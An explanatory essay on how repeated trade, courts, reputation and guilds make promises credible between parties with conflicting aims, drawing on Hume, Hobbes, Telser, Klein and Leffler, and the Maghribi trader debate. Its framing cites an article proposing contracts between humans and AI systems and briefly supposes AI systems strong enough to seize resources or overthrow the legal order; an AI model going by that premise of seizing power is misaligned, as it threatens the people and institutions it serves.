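# How mutually beneficial exchange can make promises credible between parties with conflicting aims

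## Why exchange benefits both sides and why promises to exchange are hard to trust

Positive-sum exchange is trade in which each side gives up something it values less than what it gets, so both end up better off. People trade this way every day with shopkeepers, employers and foreign firms whose aims they do not share, and usually neither side robs the other. Two fields try to explain when people trade honestly and peacefully. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and the economics of conflict treats fighting and theft as alternatives to production and trade. Both often start from two parties with misaligned interests, meaning that they pursue different goals and neither cares about the other's for its own sake. Each could gain by cheating or attacking the other, but they may keep their bargains if continued trade is worth more to each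 of them than anything it could take, even though their goals still differ.

### What a trade creates

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), an article about contracts between humans and AI systems, starts with an example from ordinary commerce. A seller owns a good that is worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who pays her 3 for it. The seller gains 2, because she receives 3 for something worth 1 to her, and the buyer gains 3, because he gets something worth 6 to him for 3. Together they gain 5, the difference between what the good is worth to each of them.

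The price does not affect that total. At a price of 5, the seller would gain 4 and the buyer 1, which still adds up to 5. Any price between 1 and 6 leaves both better off, and outside that range one of them would refuse. Economists call this total the gains from trade. It comes from moving the good to the person who has more use for it, even though nothing new has been made.

Trade also changes what people make. The economist Milton Friedman (1981), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, imagines several Robinson Crusoe households on separate islands, each supplying all its own needs. Once they come into contact, each can concentrate on a few products and trade for the rest. Total output rises because people are good at different things. It would rise even if they were identical, because a person who sticks to one activity gets better at it.

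Friedman claims that both sides benefit from an exchange provided that it is voluntary and reasonably well informed. In his example, consent indicates a benefit because a household that declines to trade can go back to producing for itself, assuming its neighbours leave it alone. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint also prefers the deal to the alternative, but does not gain from it. Information matters because a buyer who unknowingly accepts a fake worth only 2 to him loses 1 on the trade.

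A trade makes the world richer only if the traders gain more than outsiders lose. If using the good fills the neighbours' houses with smoke, at a cost to them of 7, the traders' gain of 5 becomes an overall loss of 2, even though both traders are pleased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) lists the absence of such side effects, open information and the absence of one-sided bargaining power among the assumptions behind a well-known theorem, which says that markets reach a point where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. These strict conditions never hold in practice, but a single trade needs much less to produce a gain. Unequal bargaining power in a single trade often affects how the traders split the 5 more than whether they gain it at all.

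### Why the trade may not happen

To enter a beneficial exchange, people must first recognise that it is beneficial and then be able to commit to their side of it. In *The fundamental problem of exchange*, the economic historian Avner Greif (2000) treats these as two parts of one problem, and failure in either part can prevent a deal.

Two parties are most likely to overlook a mutually beneficial exchange when each knows only its own valuation. The buyer has a reason to pretend that the good is worth only 2 to him, and the seller has a reason to insist that she would not sell it for less than 5. If neither backs down, they miss a trade that would have benefited both.

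Commitment is harder, because it can fail even when both sides know everything. Take the buyer and seller after they have agreed on a price and before either has done anything. He can pay or not pay, and she can deliver or not deliver. Salib and Goldstein call this the goods game and give it the following payoffs, with the buyer's first:

| | Seller delivers | Seller does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
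| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Buyer does not pay** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The buyer does better by not paying, whatever the seller does. If she delivers, he gets 3 by paying and 5 by not paying, since he then has both the goods and his money. If she does not deliver, he gets 0 by paying and 1 by not paying. The seller likewise does better by keeping the goods, which gets her 5 rather than 3 if he pays and 1 rather than 0 if he does not. So the buyer does not pay and the seller does not deliver, and each ends with 1 when each could have had 3.

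These payoffs are schematic and do not follow from the 1, 6 and 3 of the original trade, but that trade has the same structure. If the buyer starts with 3 in cash and the seller starts with the good, the buyer ends with 9 if he gets the good for nothing, 6 if they trade, 3 if nothing happens, and 0 if he pays and receives nothing. The seller ends with 4 if he is paid and keeps the good, 3 if they trade, 1 if nothing happens, and 0 if he hands over the good and is not paid. Each ranks the four outcomes in the same order as in the goods game, and the argument for cheating depends only on that order.

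A game with this ordering is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by defecting (here, cheating) whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The name comes from a story about two arrested accomplices in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each freedom for confessing if the other stays silent, so both confess, and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version closer to commerce. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each would like two caps best. Each must choose whether to keep a cap or give it away. Keeping it is better for each whatever the other does, so they fail to make a swap that would benefit both.

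The parties in these stories don't have to be malicious, or even selfish. Two charities with different causes could end up in the same position if each wanted the other's money for its own good works. Each side needs to know only its own payoffs, so neither has to guess what the other will do.

Both parties cheating is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If both perform, each gets 3, and either could get 5 by cheating instead. If only one cheats, the other gets 0 and could get 1 by cheating too. If both cheat, each gets 1, and a party that performed alone would drop to 0. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and in this one each party gets 2 less than if both had performed.

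People sometimes avoid the problem by exchanging goods and money at the same moment, but as Salib and Goldstein point out, that severely limits what they can agree to. A loan or a season's labour cannot work that way. Suppose the seller delivers on Monday and the buyer owes the money on Friday. On Friday the buyer gets 5 if he keeps his money and 3 if he pays, so he keeps it. The seller can predict this on Monday. She would get 0 if she delivered and 1 if she did not, so she keeps her goods. The buyer may have been sincere when he promised on Monday to pay, but he would still be better off on Friday if he did not.

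### What makes a promise credible

The seller needs a credible commitment, which is a promise she can expect the buyer to keep because keeping it will be in his interest when the time comes. In *Institutions and Credible Commitment*, the economic historian Douglass North follows the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle in calling such a promise credible in the motivational sense. A promise is credible in the imperative sense if the promiser has no choice but to keep it, as when Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before the ship came within earshot of the Sirens.

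A court can supply the first kind. The buyer makes the same promise on Monday, but if he knows that the seller can sue him for the price plus costs, he gains less by cheating her on Friday. In Salib and Goldstein's version with enforceable contracts, his payoff from cheating falls from 5 to 2. Paying still gets him 3, so he pays.

North calls it a "more or less trivial" result of game theory that people keep agreements when they gain more by keeping them than by breaking them. He complains, fairly, that the theory does not explain how to bring those conditions about. Courts are one way to do so, and the prospect of doing business again is another. Working out how much that prospect is worth requires putting a present value on future payoffs.

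The usual tool is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, written δ, that gives the present worth of one unit received next round. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 next round is worth 2.7 now, the round after that 2.43, and so on. A payoff of 3 in every round, starting now and with no fixed end, is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ),

which comes to 30 when δ is 0.9 and only 6 when δ is 0.5. Writers on the subject call the weight that future payoffs carry in a present choice the shadow of the future, and it lengthens as δ rises.

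The value of δ may reflect impatience, or the interest that money would earn in the meantime. It may also represent the chance of another round, so that 0.9 means a one-in-ten risk each time that the relationship ends. John Nash noted that these two readings are equivalent in his comments on a draft report by Merrill Flood. In 1950, Flood and Melvin Dresher had persuaded two colleagues to play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row. The second reading is often more useful for traders, since a patient party may still doubt that its partner will be around next year.

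### Breach and seizure

A breach is cheating on a single exchange, for example by taking the goods and not paying. The victim is poorer but survives, and can sue, refuse further business or warn others. Seizure means attacking the trading partner to take its resources, which permanently ends trade with it.

An arrangement that prevents breach may not prevent seizure. Suppose that the buyer and seller play the goods game repeatedly with δ at 0.9, and that each also owns resources that the other could seize for a net gain of 50. Honest trade is worth 30 to each of them. If the buyer cheats once and neither side performs again, he gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, worth 14 in all, so he does better by trading honestly. But seizure would get him 50, so the prospect of future trade does not deter it. If the net gain from seizure were only 20, the prospect of trade would deter both. Seizure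 can be harder to deter than breach because the possible gain depends on everything the partner owns rather than on the size of one transaction.

Courts also cannot enforce every promise. A court can make a buyer pay for a delivery only as long as the buyer cannot overpower the court. Salib and Goldstein argue that even if two parties can make binding contracts, a contract not to attack each other would not be credible if they were strong enough to overthrow the legal order, because after a successful attack there might be no working court and no surviving claimant.

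North's example is an absolute ruler who wants to be as rich as possible. He could confiscate everything his subjects own, but only once. He can collect more over the years by promising to let them keep part of what they produce, so he has a reason to keep his word. But the subjects know that the more they accumulate, the more he can take if he breaks the promise. North thinks the promise depends heavily on the ruler's time horizon, because a fiscal crisis, usually the result of war, can shorten it enough to make confiscation attractive.

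Some evidence suggests that people cope with weak protection against breach much better than with weak protection against seizure. In *Unbundling Institutions*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2005) compared former European colonies on how cumbersome it is to enforce a private contract and on how far the political system restrains those in power from taking property. They cite World Bank estimates that enforcing a simple commercial debt took 495 days in the Dominican Republic and 50 in New Zealand. To separate cause from effect, they predicted the first measure from the legal system each colonial power had imposed, and the second from the death rates of early settlers and population density in 1500. Countries with stronger restraints on the powerful had substantially higher incomes, more investment and more private credit. With those restraints held constant, the ease of enforcing contracts made no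 detectable difference to any of the three, though it did seem to matter for the development of stock markets.

Their explanation is that a lender who cannot rely on the courts can still charge more interest to cover expected defaults, change the form of the contract, or lend only to people she has dealt with for years. None of these options works against a government that may take everything she owns, since the government is also the final judge of contracts. The finding depends on the strong assumption that those colonial conditions affect today's economies only through these institutions. Also, a government that expropriates usually goes on ruling the people it has robbed, so this is a milder case than an attack that ends the relationship. Still, the pattern fits the view in Greif's *Commitment, Coercion, and Markets* (2025) that markets need both a way to enforce contracts and a separate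 way to restrain people with the power to coerce. Without those restraints, people may not bring their goods to market at all.

### The views and the questions that divide them

One view is that future trade is enough to make promises credible, because each side will stay honest to keep the other's business. Another is that promises need further backing, such as courts or other traders who will shun a cheat. A third is that what the two sides trade depends on what each could seize and on what each spends on arming itself to seize or resist seizure. Salib and Goldstein defend a fourth view, that many small, enforceable contracts can make peace worth more than attack, even between humans and AI systems.

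These views differ on whether a longer future favours trade or attack, since whoever seizes something also has longer to enjoy it. They also differ on whether a much stronger party will choose to trade when it could take what it wants by force. How far people keep their bargains as cheating becomes more profitable is also an open question, on which experiments provide some evidence. Whether trade prevents violence in practice is a question for the historical record.

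## The view that future trade is enough to keep both sides honest

Both sides cheat if the goods game is played only once, but most traders expect to deal with each other again. People who think future trade is enough argue that the prospect of losing those later deals keeps both sides honest, even if neither has a conscience and no court enforces their promises.

### Hume's farmers and Hobbes's Foole

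David Hume (1740), in *Of the obligation of promises*, describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain if they worked together on each field. But the farmer whose corn ripens second would have to help first, and he doubts that his neighbour would return the favour. So he doesn't help, the neighbour doesn't help him the next day, and both lose their harvests.

Hume thought people would stay selfish but could learn to serve their own interests better. A farmer with many harvests ahead helps his neighbour, even without any real kindness, because he expects help in return. The neighbour returns the help because he foresees the consequences of refusing. Hume thought people invented promises to strengthen this incentive, since anyone who makes a promise accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again in case of failure".

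Thomas Hobbes (1651) had been more pessimistic in *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan*. He wrote that where no common power can compel people to keep their agreements, anyone who performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". In the next chapter, though, he answers a character he calls the Foole, who asks why anyone should keep a covenant when they would gain by breaking it. Hobbes limits his answer to cases where the other side has already performed or where some power can compel performance. He argues that nobody survives a state of war without allies. A man who breaks his word, and thinks it reasonable to do so, can join or stay in an alliance only if the others fail to see the danger, and he cannot sensibly count on that mistake.

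Scholars disagree about how this argument works. *Hobbes' Reply to the fool* criticises two well-known reconstructions, by Gregory Kavka and Jean Hampton, yet concludes that Hobbes was right to call covenant-keeping rational. On the simplest reading, Hobbes agrees with Hume that the cheat loses later cooperation worth more than what he took. That depends on other people finding out and still being able to hurt him, but the Foole is especially interested in gains so large, such as a kingdom, that the winner no longer needs to fear anyone. Hobbes replies that nobody can reasonably expect to win a kingdom that way, and that whoever did would teach others to try the same. This is a claim about the odds, and it may be false for some would-be usurpers.

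### When honesty pays

In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Lester Telser (1980) states that a party stops dealing with the other if, and only if, the present gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of continuing. If neither party has reason to stop, the agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that both sides keep it without outside enforcement. No judge decides whether anyone has broken the agreement or works out the damages, and a victim can only end the relationship.

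Suppose that the buyer and seller play the goods game every round, and that neither will perform again once one of them has cheated. Game theorists call this the grim strategy. Honest trade earns each of them 3 a round. A cheat earns 5 now and 1 in every later round. Honesty therefore pays if

3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. In Telser's terms, a cheater gains an extra 2 today and loses 2 in every later round, and when δ is 0.5 those later losses are worth exactly 2 today. Honesty is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5 when δ is 0.6, but honesty is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7 when δ is 0.4.

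Giving future trade more weight always helps keep both sides honest in this game, although it can have the opposite effect where one side can eliminate the other. The size of the stakes makes no difference, because multiplying every payoff by a thousand raises the gain from cheating and the later losses in the same proportion.

Telser also applied his condition to the prices that keep a buyer and a seller trading. If the good worth 1 to its seller and 6 to its buyer is traded every round at a price of *p*, a buyer who cheats saves *p* once and loses 6 − *p* in each later round, so he pays only if *p* is at most 6δ. A seller who cheats keeps a good worth 1 and loses *p* − 1 in each later round, so she delivers only if *p* is at least 1/δ. The price therefore has to lie between 1.11 and 5.40 when δ is 0.9, and between 2 and 3 when δ is 0.5. When δ is below about 0.41, no price keeps both of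 them honest.

If a court enforced the deal, any price between 1 and 6 would work. Without a court, the buyer can push the price too low for the seller to keep her promise. If δ is 0.9 and the price is 1.05, she still gains from each trade, but so little that she would gain more by taking his money once and keeping the good.

### What a cheat can get elsewhere

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that a cheat earns only 1 a round afterwards. Suppose instead that he finds new partners and earns 2.5 a round from them. Honesty now pays if

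3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2.5δ / (1 − δ),

which requires a δ of at least 0.8. Cheating still brings in an extra 2 today, but it costs him only 0.5 in each later round instead of 2, so it takes a much longer future to deter him. If he could earn 3 elsewhere, he would lose nothing by moving on, and no δ below 1 would keep him honest.

Good alternatives to a trading partner are usually an advantage, but they make a person's promises to that partner harder to believe. A baker with only one mill within reach has a stronger reason to pay the miller than a baker with ten to choose from.

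Traders can sometimes cope by agreeing to less. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, considers a worker who can take her wage and then shirk. An hour of work produces one unit of output, working *h* hours costs her *e*(*h*) in effort, and if she shirks she gets *v* a round from then on. Even if she receives everything she produces, she will work *h* hours only if

δ*h* − *e*(*h*) ≥ δ*v*.

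Suppose δ is 0.6 and effort costs *h*²/20, so a ten-hour day yields the largest surplus, 5. If a worker who shirks can get no more than about 1.7 a day afterwards, she will work the full ten hours. If she can get 2.5, the most she can credibly promise is about eight and a half hours. If she can get more than 3, she cannot credibly promise to work at all, even though the job could produce a surplus of 5.

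Each side's alternatives also change over time. *Does Trade Foster Contract Enforcement?* (Anderson, 2008) models traders who sign contracts before they know what terms they could get elsewhere. Some of those who turn out to have good alternatives default. An agreement that usually holds may therefore collapse when a better offer comes along.

How much a cheat can earn elsewhere depends on what his new partners know. If they had all heard about him and refused to deal, he would again earn 1 a round and the threshold would return to 0.5. News of cheating may spread unaided in a small market, but in a larger one someone has to pass it on, and some merchants set up institutions to do this.

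### Future profit as a bond

A cheat may have nothing to lose even when everyone hears about him at once. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, consider a firm whose customers cannot judge the quality of its product before they buy. If the firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and never trusts it again. But under perfect competition the price only just covers the firm's costs, including what its owners could earn in another business. The firm therefore loses nothing when its customers leave, so it cheats.

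Customers can prevent this by paying more than the product costs to make. Suppose a good unit costs 10 and a shoddy one 6, the firm sells one unit each period, and the interest rate is 5% a period. Cheating saves the firm 4, once. A margin of 0.20 on every future sale is worth 0.20 / 0.05, which is also 4. So customers can trust the firm only if it charges at least 10.20. At an interest rate of 20%, they would have to pay at least 10.80. Klein and Leffler call the extra "protection money", and they trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

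These margins attract new firms. The new firms cannot win customers by charging less, because customers take a lower price as a sign that the seller will cheat. Instead they compete by spending money on things that would be worthless to anyone else, such as a sign with the firm's name on it or a carpet cut to fit the shop, until the extra profit is gone. A firm can earn that money back only by staying in business, so the spending acts as a bond that the firm forfeits if it cheats. Klein and Leffler explain celebrity endorsements the same way. An endorsement works as long as customers can see that the firm paid a lot for the advertisement, whether or not the celebrity uses the product.

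Klein and Leffler offer only a little evidence. Unbranded products had 7% of the market for ordinary aspirin in the late 1970s but 1% of the market for children's aspirin, where parents presumably care more about quality. That fits the theory, but parents may just be more cautious. Klein and Leffler also cite Stewart Macaulay's 1963 study of business firms, though they call his evidence "sketchy". The firms seldom threatened to sue each other and relied mainly on the prospect of losing future business.

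In some markets no margin is large enough to keep a seller honest. If a cheat can expand production enormously at almost no cost, a higher price mostly makes cheating more profitable. Their example is money, since a private issuer could print as much of it as he liked. They also assume that theft is impossible, so they consider only how the bond protects customers against breach.

### What the folk theorem proves

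Game theorists have known since the 1950s that repetition can support cooperation in a very wide range of games. They call this result the folk theorem because it circulated before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, start from the payoff that each party can secure however the others behave. In the goods game this minimum is 1, since someone who always cheats never gets less. Any average payoffs that the game makes possible and that give each party more than this minimum can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that the game has no fixed end and δ is close enough to 1.

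These equilibria depend on threats, which deter cheating only if the victim would carry them out. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, the economist James Friedman (1971) had everyone respond to cheating by returning to an equilibrium of the single game. In the goods game, both sides then cheat from that point on. The threat is believable because cheating is each side's best response once it expects the other to cheat. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that harsher punishments can also be believable, even when they hurt the punisher, if the parties also punish anyone who fails to punish. Their result always holds for two parties but needs an extra condition for more.

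The theorem's weakness is that it allows so many equilibria. With δ at 0.9, honest trade in every round is an equilibrium of the repeated goods game, but so is cheating in every round. In another equilibrium, the seller delivers every round and the buyer pays only every other round. The buyer averages 4 a round and the seller averages 1.5, which she accepts because she would get 1 if trade ended. The theorem proves that patient parties can cooperate, but it gives no reason to expect that they will, because if each is convinced that the other will cheat, both will cheat, however patient they are.

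If the two can talk, they are unlikely to agree to cheat each other forever, but talking can also undermine the threat to end cooperation. Farrell and Maskin (1989) point out that ending cooperation for good may hurt the innocent party as well as the guilty one. After the buyer cheats, he can suggest that they resume cooperating. The seller gets 3 a round if she agrees and 1 if she refuses. If he expects her to agree, he has no reason not to cheat.

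A smaller penalty can solve this. Suppose a buyer who cheats must pay once and receive nothing before normal trade resumes. He gets 0 in that round and she gets 5, so she doesn't want to waive the penalty. He gains 2 by cheating and loses 3 in the next round, which deters him if δ is at least two-thirds. This threshold is higher than 0.5 because one bad round is a lighter punishment than the permanent end of trade.

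### Why a known last round ruins trade

All of this assumes that nobody knows when trade will end. Suppose that the buyer and seller know they will trade exactly ten times. In round ten there is no later trade to lose, so both cheat. In round nine both know that they will cheat in round ten whatever happens, so they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. Fudenberg and Maskin confirm that cheating every time is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end. Klein and Leffler likewise conclude that no margin is high enough to keep a firm honest if its customers know when it will close.

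An uncertain end avoids the problem because the two sides never know that a round is their last. If neither side is impatient, δ is the chance of another round, and honest trade needs that chance to be at least one half. In theory, a relationship with an even chance of ending after each round can support honest trade, even though it lasts only two rounds on average, while one that is certain to stop after a thousand rounds cannot. Customers of firms that may close at any time will sometimes be cheated, as Klein and Leffler acknowledge, but they can still gain on average.

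However, the uncertainty has to last. If both sides know that the chance of another round will be too small to support any cooperation after a certain date, they will cheat from that date on, and cooperation in the earlier rounds will unravel as before.

Sensible people seem unlikely to cheat in the first of a thousand rounds, and Fudenberg and Maskin note that people often cooperate in long games with a known end. They describe an explanation developed a few years earlier by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, in which a slight doubt about the other side is enough to sustain cooperation.

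Suppose there are 100 rounds, future payoffs count in full, and the seller thinks there is a 5% chance that the buyer is an honest type who cheats only if cheated first. If she cheats in round one, trade ends and she gets at most 5 in that round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. If she keeps her side of the deal until he cheats, she gets 300 from an honest buyer and at least 99 from a selfish one, for an average of at least 109. So she starts out honest, and a selfish buyer has good reason to act like an honest one until near the end.

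This restores cooperation, but it doesn't narrow the range of outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that any outcome the folk theorem allows can be an equilibrium, depending on which small doubt one assumes.

### Why relationships start small

People who don't yet trust each other often begin with a small deal. This helps if later deals will be larger, because a cheat then gives up more than he takes. Small stakes alone don't make anyone more honest, since the threshold of 0.5 is the same at any scale. In the goods game, the threshold falls from 0.5 to about 0.42 if the payoffs grow by 20% every round, and rises to about 0.63 if they shrink by 20% every round. Klein and Leffler likewise find that customers can trust a growing firm at a lower margin.

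Ray's model explains why rewards also tend to come late. When the risk of shirking limits what the two sides can agree to and the employer has some bargaining power, the best arrangements have the worker's hours increase at first while her pay barely covers her effort. After that, her hours stay constant and she receives everything she produces. A bonus promised for year five gives her a reason to work in each of the first four years, a reason she would lose once it was paid. Similarly, a lender starts with small sums and takes all the proceeds, then lends more and lets the borrower keep the surplus.

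Ray assumes that the employer is bound only by the current round's deal. Once the worker receives everything she produces, the employer makes no profit from her and has little reason to keep her on. Ray acknowledges that this raises doubts about whether employers would keep their side of the bargain.

In *Gradualism in Free Trade Agreements*, Chisik (1998) gives a different reason for starting small. Trade itself can increase what each side would lose from a later break. In his model, two countries would both gain from abolishing tariffs, but if export capacity is slow or costly to convert to other uses, neither could trust the other to abolish them all at once. They can trust each other to make a small cut. Exporters respond by building capacity for the partner's market, and that capacity would lose much of its value in a trade war. Both governments then have more to lose, so they can commit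 to a further cut.

The free trade agreement between the United States and Israel, which took effect in September 1985, phased out tariffs over ten years and left the most sensitive industries until last. This schedule is consistent with Chisik's model, but other economists explain such delays by the cost of moving workers out of industries that face new imports. Chisik doubts that this cost is the main reason, because Mexico, soon after its agreement with the United States, signed one with France that would have displaced still more workers.

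His model also implies that hard-to-reverse investments make an agreement harder to start but easier to keep. If one country specialises before its partner does, the partner can raise tariffs on goods that the first country can no longer easily stop producing. Once both have specialised, each has more to lose from a trade war than it could gain by starting one.

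## The view that promises need backing beyond future trade

The prospect of future trade does little to keep people honest if they will never meet again and nobody else hears who cheated. Many useful deals are like this. A merchant at a distant fair buys from strangers, and most people buy a house from someone they will never deal with again. Those who think promises need further backing look for something that discourages cheating even in these deals, which might be an enforcer who punishes cheats or a hostage that each side hands over in advance. The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a person's own character could be enough.

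### Hobbes on covenants and power

Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for an enforcer. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words," he wrote in *Leviathan*, and he thought words too weak to restrain ambition, greed and anger. He concluded that people need a common power that can threaten a punishment greater than what they expect to gain by breaking their agreements.

In the goods game, a party who cheats an honest partner gets 5 instead of 3, so a fine of more than 2 removes the temptation if every cheat is caught. If the enforcer catches only half of all cheats, the fine has to be more than 4. The fine can work even if the buyer and seller never meet again, and if the threat deters all cheating, the enforcer never has to punish anyone.

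But an enforcer has to find out who cheated and be able to reach him. The enforcer also has to be strong enough to punish, which usually makes him strong enough to rob. Medieval merchants faced both problems.

### A judge without police

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, ask how European merchants enforced contracts before states could do it for them. By the end of the eleventh century, a code called the Law Merchant governed most commercial dealings in Europe, and private judges drawn from the merchants administered it. A judge could rule against a man who had already left the fair but could not jail him or seize his goods, so it isn't obvious why the man would pay.

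Merchants would not need a judge if they all knew how everyone else had behaved. Even if they met a new partner every round, they could use the one-round penalty that works between two regular partners. A trader who cheated would have to let his next partner cheat him before anyone dealt honestly with him again. This penalty deters him at the same δ of two-thirds, and the next partner is willing to punish him because she profits from it.

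If no two traders ever meet twice and nobody knows anything about a new partner's past, a trader who cheats today loses nothing later. Everyone therefore cheats in every round, however patient they are.

Milgrom and his co-authors add a judge who keeps records. Before each trade, either party can pay the judge a fee to learn whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. The two then trade. A party who has been cheated can pay to bring a complaint, but only if she consulted the judge before the trade. The judge investigates, makes no mistakes, and awards damages if the complaint is valid. If the cheat refuses to pay them, the judge records the unpaid judgment and tells later partners who ask.

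The goods game fits their model, so its numbers can show why each step is worth taking. Suppose consulting the judge costs 0.4, a complaint costs 1, the award is 3, and δ is 0.9. An honest trader now earns 2.6 a round after the fee. A trader with an unpaid judgment earns 1, since nobody will deal honestly with him.

- A cheat pays the award because refusing would cost him 1.6 in every later round, worth 14.4 today, and the award is only 3.
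- The victim complains because she spends 1 and receives 3.
- Traders are honest in the first place because cheating brings in an extra 2 and then costs 3.
- They consult the judge because a trader who skips the fee cannot complain afterwards. Her partner knows this and will cheat her, so she saves 0.4 and ends up with 1 instead of 2.6.

The last incentive matters because checking a stranger's record mostly benefits other people. Checking deters the stranger from cheating anyone, but the person who checks bears the cost. The judge gives each trader a selfish reason to check by hearing complaints only from those who have done so.

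The award has to fall within a certain range. With a fee of *Q*, a complaint cost of *C* and an award of *J*, and with nothing lost when money changes hands, the system works if *J* is at least 2, at least *C*, and no more than

(2 − *Q*)δ / (1 − δ).

If the award is too small, people will cheat and pay it, or victims won't bother to complain. If it is too large, cheats will refuse to pay. When δ is 0.6, the upper limit is 2.4, so a cheat would not pay an award of 3. With a fee of 0.4, some award will work as long as δ is at least about 0.56. Without the fee, the threshold would be 0.5, the same as for permanent partners who use the grim strategy, so the judge's records make strangers almost as trustworthy as those partners.

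The system can also work when costs are high. In one of the paper's examples, it works with δ at 0.9 even though cheating is seven times as profitable as honest trade, the fee takes a third of the profit, a complaint costs three times the profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way to the victim. In equilibrium the traders pay only the fee, because nobody cheats and so nobody complains.

Milgrom and colleagues point to similar arrangements at the Champagne fairs, the centre of European commerce in the late twelfth and early thirteenth centuries. The fairs controlled entry and kept out merchants with unpaid judgments, so traders inside knew without asking that anyone they met there was in good standing. This resemblance does not test the model, and Milgrom and colleagues admit that a model with a single trading centre cannot explain what stopped a cheat from moving to another one. They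 think states eventually took over because a state that can seize a debtor's property doesn't need every merchant to keep paying for information.

A judge may also be corrupt. He could threaten to report a false judgment against an honest trader unless she pays him a bribe. In one equilibrium, she refuses because she expects that paying once would invite the same demand every time. She stays away for a round and he loses his fee, so he has no reason to make the threat. Bribery is harder to prevent when a trader really has an unpaid judgment, because he can offer the judge part of what he expects to steal from his next partner, and both gain if the judge hides the record. Milgrom and his co-authors leave that problem unsolved.

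### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants called the Maghribi traders did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. They relied on agents in distant ports, who could steal the goods or lie about the price. Avner Greif has argued since 1989 that the traders solved this problem mainly through reputation. An agent who cheated one trader could expect to lose the business of the others.

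Greif's model explains why a merchant who wasn't cheated would still refuse to hire a known cheat. If everyone expects the cheat to find no more work, he has less to lose than other agents and is more likely to cheat again. Each merchant therefore does better by hiring someone else, even if past cheating reveals nothing about the agent's character. Merchants have no such reason if they expect only the victim's friends to react. Greif thinks the traders of Genoa a century later were in that position and relied more on courts.

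*Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* rejects this account. In it, Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the Maghribis used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with their agents, that some also belonged to a web of trusted associates, and that none of Greif's examples shows that a wider coalition existed. When a draft appeared, the economist Peter Klein called it startling in *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?* (2008), and listed among its claims that the Maghribis also traded heavily with outsiders. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that courts had played only a marginal role in controlling overseas agents.

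The evidence comes mostly from the Cairo Geniza, a store of old papers in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. The traders left papers there because the documents might contain the name of God. The main published collection has 818 documents by or about known traders, mostly letters and only 26 court records. Greif (2012) goes through five disputed cases in *The Maghribi traders*.

A trader in Jerusalem called Abun ben Sadaqa was accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that his correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters, and later that nobody in the area would go into business with him. Edwards and Ogilvie thought his accusers had spoken in a court of law. Greif answered that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any place where people gathered.

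In another case, Khalluf ben Musa of Palermo sold a partner's pepper cheaply and then got a better price for his own. He shared the gain with his partner, although the law did not require it and he planned to do less business with him. Greif thinks he was protecting his reputation among the other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to end the partnership without trouble.

Both sides can find support in the case of Yahya ben Musa, a Tunisian agent accused around 1040 of keeping the proceeds of a sale. His accuser, the merchant Yaqub ibn Allan, went to court several times. When that failed, he asked the court to repeat his claim and threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. Yahya wrote that people had turned against him and that those who owed money were withholding it. Edwards and Ogilvie reply that the debts belonged to his father's estate and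 that the case shows the legal system at work.

These letters are good evidence that an accusation could damage a trader's dealings with people he had not wronged. They are weaker evidence that the whole group acted together, since a few friends of the accuser could have done much of the damage. They also cannot settle how much the courts mattered. In the secondary sources his critics cite, Greif counts only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. Edwards and Ogilvie answer that the surviving documents are too skewed a sample for such counts to mean much. The absence of Muslim court cases supports their point, since the documents come from a synagogue, which was unlikely to hold a Muslim court's files.

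The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Greif accepts that the Maghribis used courts to settle accounts, register agreements and make misconduct public. A court that publicises cheating so that other traders will avoid the cheat does much the same job as the judge in the law merchant model.

### Who restrains the enforcer?

A ruler with soldiers can do more harm than a judge who only keeps records, because the ruler can take everything a merchant has brought to town. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued in 1994 that merchant guilds helped prevent such seizures, and Greif restated the argument in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. They use "guild" to mean any organisation that could coordinate merchants trading abroad, including some city governments.

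The prospect of future taxes gives a ruler reason to treat merchants well while there are few of them, since a merchant he robs will not come back. As trade grows, each merchant matters less, until one more would add nothing to the total because the others already serve almost every customer.

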